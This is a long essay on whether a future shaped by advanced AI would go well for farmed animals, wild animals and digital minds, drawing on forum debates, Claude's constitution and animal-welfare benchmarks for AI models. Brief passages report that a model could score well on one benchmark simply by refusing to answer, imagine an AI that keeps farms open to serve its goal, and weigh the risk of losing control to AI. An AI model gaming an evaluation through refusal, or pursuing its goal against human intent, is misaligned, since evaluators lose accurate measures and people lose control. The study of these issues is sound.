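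This argument supports the second premise less than it first appears to. MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether humanity would achieve most of the value the future could hold, and they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve that much. Sparing hens from cages requires much less agreement. Two people who never agree on what the best possible experience is can still both object to someone burning a pig. The argument applies better to digital minds, because people would also disagree about which systems can feel anything at all.

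MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. If most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them better at low cost, a minority who did care could pay them to do so. The essay considers minorities as small as one person in a million, weighted by power. Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill now expects a surviving civilisation to achieve 5–10% of the value it could, up from less than 1% in *What We Owe the Future*. For advocates, this means a committed minority with secure property and the right to bargain might achieve much of what they could by persuading a majority.

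But trade could fail in several ways. If a few people held all the power, the minority might have nothing to offer. A majority could ban the things the minority valued most. Bargaining also allows extortion, since someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who cared made concessions. Widening the moral circle would not remove that danger and might increase it, because a threat to hurt animals works only on people who mind. Animals and digital minds might therefore need rules against such threats as much as they need more sympathisers.

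### If farming stops paying

Animal farming might also end without anyone's values changing. In *What success looks like for animals*, jlmasterson expects AI to speed up research on alternatives to meat, and automation to erode the advantage that farms and slaughterhouses get from low-paid workers. The post compares this with abolition, which British industrialists found easier to support because they relied less on income from slavery. But plant-based meat costs about twice as much per pound as beef and more than four times as much as chicken, according to the sales data the post cites. Automation would also make chicken cheaper, and so harder to match on price.

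Pessimists add that what people eat depends on culture as well as price, taste and convenience. Culture changes over generations, and longer lives could keep people around who remember "real" meat and want it back. The pessimists' main evidence is a study by Malan, Bartolotto and colleagues (2022) of a dining hall at the University of California, Los Angeles, that introduced dishes made with Impossible plant-based meat. The researchers compared its sales with those of two other campus restaurants, using records of 645,822 main dishes sold in the autumn terms of 2018 and 2019. Students had already paid for their meals, so the Impossible dishes cost them nothing extra.

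Those dishes made up just over 11% of main-dish sales at the hall. Beef sales fell, but according to Food Politics' *Promoting low carbon items in dining halls* (2022), sales of other vegetarian dishes fell too, so some of the new dishes probably replaced meals that already contained no meat. The study is good evidence against the idea that people will drop beef as soon as an alternative costs the same, but it can't show much more than that. The researchers did not assign students to dining halls at random, and students could move between them. The hall also ran a campaign for low-carbon food at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the new dishes. Sales over a single term are also weak evidence of what people would eat after decades in which meat was the more expensive option.

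Pessimists also cite a Pew Research Center poll in which fewer people morally disapproved of eating meat than of using contraception. That suggests few people would vote to end animal farming on principle, though someone can approve of eating meat and still object to how farms produce it.

Even if economic pressures ended farming, other nonhumans might not benefit. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, thinks, like Anthis, that farming may prove too inefficient to last. Wild animals are a harder case, because humans didn't breed them and may feel no duty to help them. Wild animals could also spread to other planets, as MichaelA's argument supposes. Eckerström Liedholm adds that simulated minds unlike those of humans or animals might eventually have almost all experiences. Advocates may therefore have campaigned least for the nonhumans most at risk.

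### The 2026 debate

The EA Forum debated these questions from 23 to 29 March 2026. *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* gave the debate statement, "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", and defined "probably" as a 70% chance. Toby Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026) collected comments from people who voted on a sliding scale. One voter, Steven Rouk, described the final chart as leaning slightly towards "disagree". Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree".

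That is weaker evidence of pessimism than it sounds. Someone who thought animals had a 60% chance of doing well should have disagreed with the statement. Michael Dickens, who put the chance at about 70%, wondered whether that meant voting in the exact middle. Jim Buhler voted for 0% agreement without believing that animals would do badly. Buhler thought the considerations on each side were too many and too uncertain to support a view either way.

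On the optimistic side, the commenter OscarD argued in Tremlett's thread that as intelligence becomes cheap, outcomes will depend less on cost and more on what people ultimately value, and more people value animals' welfare than value their suffering. Erich Grunewald thought technology had harmed animals mainly by making meat cheap. Meat may be close to its limits on price and taste, while the alternatives have much more room to improve, so at some point acting on better values would become cheap. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok* argues more simply that if humans have extreme abundance and share 1% of it with animals, the animals will have extreme abundance too.

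People might plausibly spend 1% of their wealth on helping animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, and they take this as evidence that wealth doesn't make people very generous. But a gift to some animals wouldn't protect the rest. People could spend that 1% on sanctuaries while the other 99% of their wealth depended on digital minds they treated badly.

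On the other side, several people in Tremlett's thread pointed out that industrialisation went well for humans but also produced the factory farm. Federica Monte worried that farmers could use AI to monitor disease and stress just closely enough to pack animals in more tightly without killing them. Elif Özdemir thought trillions of animals might have been spared if the Industrial Revolution had happened in a society that already cared about them, which suggests that it matters whether moral concern comes before a new technology or after it.

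Hannah McKay's post, featured in *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, challenged the assumption that AGI would solve cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Even with the science done, the product would have to get past regulators, politicians and consumers. If it had an 80% chance at each of three independent hurdles, it would have only a 51% chance of clearing them all. The real hurdles are probably not independent, since a very cheap product would help with more than one, but good odds at each step can still leave overall success in doubt.

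Eckerström Liedholm put the chance that animals would do well, given that humans did, at about 30%. On this view, AGI would most likely go well for humans by adopting roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. Aidan Kankyoku, in Tremlett's thread, put the chance at 70% but still thought AI developers needed to make specific efforts on behalf of animals. Either figure is enough for the second premise, which requires only a serious risk that nonhumans will be left out. Even Kankyoku's estimate leaves a 30% chance of failure, which would be serious if the failure lasted a century, and under lock-in it could last for millions of years.

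## Whether action now would carry through

Even if lock-in may come soon and may leave nonhumans out, advocates still have to choose between acting now and waiting until they know more. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows what that choice depends on.

Let q be the probability that values lock in before some later date. Work done at that date has an effect only if lock-in hasn't happened, which has probability 1 − q. Waiting is therefore better only if later work would be more than 1/(1 − q) times as effective as work today. If q is 30%, later work must be more than 1.43 times as effective. If q is 2%, the threshold is only 1.02, so even a small gain in knowledge would justify the wait.

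The formula assumes that today's work lasts until lock-in. If only half its effect would survive that long, the threshold halves, and at q = 30% later work would need to be only 0.71 times as effective as today's work. A high chance of early lock-in is therefore not enough to justify acting now. The formula also leaves out animal suffering in the meantime, which is a reason to act now whatever happens later.

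Work done later might be better, because advocates may know more by then, for instance about which beings can suffer, and AI could do much of their research cheaply. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* adds that greater wealth and cheaper meat substitutes could make campaigns more cost-effective, which would favour recruiting and building up reserves first. But the same post suggests the present may be an unusually influential time. A few people are now writing the first rules for how AI systems should behave, and they may be harder to reach once every industry wants to influence those rules.

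### Would the effects last?

In July 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI, advised the animal charity Anima International on how advanced AI should change animal advocacy. They developed their advice in a sprint of two to three days and call it very shallow. They expect AI to have changed almost everything by about 2035, and think most of the methods that help animals today would stop working. They therefore value effects beyond then at roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to persist.

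Vaintrob and West argue that the vast size of the future doesn't by itself justify acting on a tiny chance of improving it, because without a specific reason to expect a good effect, a bad one is about as likely. They apply the same reasoning to food companies' pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. An earlier estimate of Anima International's work in Poland put the median time such pledges stay relevant at 37 years. Vaintrob and West cut this to nine by applying a rough discount for AI, which they call oversimplified.

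One commenter thought they had gone too far, and set out six ways the world might look in 2050:

1. No physical humans are left.
2. Humans remain, but food has changed completely.
3. People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
4. The world has changed radically, but McDonald's survives.
5. AGI has turned out to be about as important as the internet.
6. There is no AGI.

A cage-free pledge by McDonald's could still matter in the last three, and the commenter thought these were too likely to ignore. The reply was that even normal-looking futures would probably be stranger than the commenter imagined. Companies already use a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and upheaval across the whole economy would give them a stronger excuse. A world that could run McDonald's without human workers would probably also find something more profitable than battery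 cages, perhaps something crueller. The replier agreed that pledges shouldn't be discounted much if AGI is like the internet.

The commenter has a good case for continuing to campaign for hens. But the pledge is safest in the futures that AI changes least, and in those futures advocates face no deadline from AI. The pledge survives radical change only in the fourth scenario, and another commenter noted that people there might be rich enough to pay for cage-free eggs even without it. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that today's pledges would shape values at lock-in.

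In *What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book of the same name, the journalist Kelsey Piper raises a broader doubt. She accepts that people have sometimes changed values in ways that lasted for centuries, but asks how many others tried and failed. The founders of the United States had lasting influence, but others with similar hopes saw the governments they founded collapse. Some institutions outlive their founders but come to hold values the founders wouldn't recognise. Even for simple aid programmes, good evidence is hard to get. The charity evaluator GiveWell has spent more than a decade trying to work out how cost-effective it is to give children deworming medicine, and has narrowed its estimates only a little.

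Piper concludes that without lock-in there is little reason to change people's values for the sake of the distant future. With lock-in, the case depends on which failure is more likely. MacAskill worries most that people will give AI the wrong goals, and puts the chance of losing control to AI at around 3% this century. Piper thinks people are more likely to fail to give AI the goals they intend. If so, a more compassionate public would make little difference, because the AI wouldn't follow the public's values.

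### Which people to persuade

Broad public advocacy, the most familiar response, would matter most if AI ends up acting on everyone's preferences, or if voters keep control of the institutions that govern it. It might also influence AI directly, since companies train models on text from the internet. One animal advocate argued during the EA Forum's 2026 debate that protests and news coverage leave a record from which future models could learn that many people opposed factory farming. That is possible, but the same models also learn from far more recipes and meat advertisements.

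Gregory Lewis also argued that anyone who takes the AI argument seriously should change which campaigns they support, because the campaigns that help the most animals now are unlikely to be the ones that most improve the values of AI. If the people who build AI matter most, Lewis wrote, opening a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind looks better than trying to abolish factory farming. Campaigns for pets help few animals, but they might deserve another look because they could be a good way to get people to care about animals in general.

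Anthis replied that a petting zoo would provoke a backlash, and that it is hard to move AI researchers far from the views of the people around them. Anthis still favoured work on farmed animals because it was neglected and because factory farms resemble the futures most worth preventing, in which society ignores vast numbers of suffering beings. A third commenter pointed out that wild animals are even more numerous and more neglected. Anthis answered that neglect was an even stronger reason to advocate for digital minds. The Sentience Institute's founders had considered focusing on digital minds, but thought a new organisation would struggle to make progress.

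Lewis's argument is stronger in this exchange. Anthis's replies are reasonable grounds for running farm campaigns in 2018, when cultivated meat was attracting attention and few people took digital minds seriously. But they don't show that farm campaigns are a good way to influence AI, which an advocate who expects lock-in within ten years would need to show.

### Writing nonhumans into AI

Advocates could instead try to influence the documents that AI companies use to shape their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic gives it a crucial role in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character, though it doesn't fully apply to some specialised models. It lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among more than a dozen things Claude should weigh. The advocate in the 2026 debate quoted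 that line and said that no leading company had publicly set out to align a model to animal welfare before Anthropic added it.

The constitution also covers Claude itself. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2026) quotes Anthropic as unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter morally. Anthropic has since gone further by prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" in its usage policy (Harkness 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*). Suleyman insists that AI systems feel nothing, fears that a model trained to think it might have rights would be impossible to control, and wants the public to settle the matter before such training becomes normal. This is an argument from urgency for the opposite conclusion, so advocates for digital minds won't be the only people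 trying to act before it is too late.

To see whether such documents change anything, researchers need a way to measure how models treat animals. AnimalHarmBench, a standard set of test questions, first appeared in 2025. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* explains that the questions included combinations of 50 kinds of animal with 50 templates, such as what a given animal is good for. Three AI models judged whether each answer made harm more likely. But Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on behalf of all sentient beings, found that a model could score well by refusing to answer. The test also penalised help with illegal animal rescues while treating intensive farming as neutral.

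Sentient Futures helped build a second version, now called ANIMA, which began with 26 questions. An AI judge marks each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the model considers the animals' interests and whether it suggests a less harmful option. Scores run from 0 to 1. In the first results, GPT-4.1 scored highest among the leading companies' models, at 0.72, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.65.

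The marking is open to dispute. When asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Claude Haiku chose the boar because its loss would do more ecological damage. The judge marked this as prejudice, but a commenter couldn't see what was prejudiced about it. The scores are also hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* describes a test in which the model Qwen3-32B played either someone opposed to all discrimination by species or a strict follower of Descartes, who thought animals were machines. The benchmark ranked the two roles correctly, but scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. With no role to play, Qwen often recommended animal products without comment and still scored 0.79.

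The results on individual criteria are more useful. In Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, four models scored at least 0.92 for avoiding prejudice between species, but only 0.25 to 0.48 for taking precautions with unfamiliar beings that might be sentient, which is the criterion closest to the problem of digital minds.

Claude's scores later improved sharply. In Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, the benchmark's makers report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored best of all the models tested, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored worst. They credit the constitution's instruction about animals. The advocate who quoted the line at first credited it too, but withdrew the claim after further research and gave more weight to Anthropic's general practice of teaching values. That practice could explain why Claude beats its rivals, but not why Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 so clearly if both had similar training. A better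 test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with the line.

A high score may also have little effect on what a model does. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that the earlier tests measure what models write, not what they do when given tools. In the travel-agent test, CaML, a group that tries to train compassion into AI, had models buy tickets for customers. With no instructions about animal welfare, Claude Opus 4.6 chose an outing that didn't harm animals 31.9% of the time, and GPT-5.2, the best model, did so 45.1% of the time. In a later round with ten models, *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* reports that none beat the 65% expected from choosing at random. The harmful outings matched the wording of the requests, so the models may have chosen them just to fit what the customer asked for. Their scores rose when the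 instructions described a more ethical company.

Even a value that does affect behaviour may not survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion. It scored 77% on the benchmark, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 further examples unrelated to animals. This is the most direct evidence on whether such training lasts, and it is discouraging, although companies use far more data at both stages, so the figures may not carry over to their models.

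Vaintrob and West suggest that changes might outlast a single model because companies may copy today's documents into later training methods, and because today's models produce text that helps train their successors. A regulation or a long-term commitment from a company would probably last longer than a line in one model's constitution. According to Faunalytics, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists risk to non-human welfare among the risks companies should consider. But economic pressure may matter more than any model's values, just as a farmer who cares about animals still has to compete with farms that treat them worse.

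### How success could do harm

Advocates might also lock in the wrong rule. For example, the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. In the comments on their post, West or Vaintrob pointed out that this sounds kind to animals but could stop people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain. Another commenter imagined an AI that keeps farms open because its goal is to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, which it can't do if there are none. A third thought that any AI capable of such a mistake would probably wipe out humanity anyway. That may be true of the AI that keeps farms open, but an AI could follow the rule about genes exactly as its drafters intended and still leave animals worse off.

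One approach is to give AI broad principles and leave the details for later. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* looks for the smallest set of values that would make the future good for animals. One candidate value is extending compassion and fairness to every being that can suffer, whatever it is made of. The author is about 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, but only 85% confident that it should aim to reduce suffering and increase happiness, since something else, such as autonomy, might matter more. Current training can't reliably teach an AI these differences in confidence, so the AI could treat a tentative belief as a fixed rule.

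The bullfight results show the weakness of this approach, because a model can endorse compassion in general and still book tickets to a bullfight. It may need training on specific cases before it applies the principle. Advocates have to be specific enough to change behaviour without fixing answers they may later regret. Training on easy cases, such as choosing higher-welfare eggs when they cost slightly more, seems a sensible compromise. Nobody yet knows whether a model trained that way would make good decisions about harder cases, such as whether to re-engineer wild animals.

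Lobbying could also backfire. Beth Barnes of METR warned the advocate from the 2026 debate that if animal groups press AI companies to adopt their values, every other interest group may do the same. Meat producers have more money than animal charities, and governments have more power than either. The warning is strongest while few groups are lobbying, because staying silent would no longer help once the others had started. Model answers that criticize people for eating meat could also provoke a backlash, and companies might respond by removing concern for animals from their models altogether.

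### Blocking particular lock-ins

Vaintrob and West are more hopeful about preventing specific decisions that could do lasting harm. They give the example of a US requirement that the Department of Agriculture buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced such rules, farms could go on raising animals for the government long after people had stopped eating meat. Treaties that protect "historical practices" could have a similar effect. Other examples include a Europe-wide ban on cultivated meat, which could last for decades, and rules that would let companies set up farms on other planets.

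Singleton (2025), in *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in*, makes a related case for acting while economic systems are changing. Singleton favours having advocates help design the rules of a new system over seeking reforms once it is running, and suggests starting with trade agreements and new measures of economic progress. On this account, industrial capitalism treated animals as units of production from the beginning, and campaigners have had to work against that ever since.

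This approach requires less of advocates than changing public morality, because they only have to persuade legislators that the government shouldn't buy pork nobody wants, not that a pig's life matters. But farmers who receive the payments would defend them, and most bad laws don't last for millions of years. Vaintrob and West had no concrete opportunities to recommend and suggested research rather than large donations.

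### Keeping the question open

Advocates could also try to keep people able to change their minds, which is the purpose of MacAskill's "long reflection". But doing so may require locking something in, a problem *What We Owe the Future* calls the "lock-in paradox". Hanson's objection about central power is a good reason to take the paradox seriously.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests more modest steps, such as having new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and the countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements and later replaced them. If AI makes history move faster, laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. MacAskill thinks temporary rules especially suit the rights of AI systems and the use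 of resources in space, because nobody yet knows enough to decide these well.

Expiry dates also put protections for nonhumans at risk. A law that excludes digital minds would lapse, but so would a law that protects hens, and hens can't campaign to renew it. If a protection came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95% chance each time, it would have only a 77% chance of surviving five renewals. Advocates who expect concern for animals to grow should welcome expiry dates, while those who expect it to shrink might prefer to make the protection permanent. Anthropic's constitution is already open to revision. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the company's warning that the document is "likely to change in important ways", so a later version could say much more about animals or stop mentioning them.
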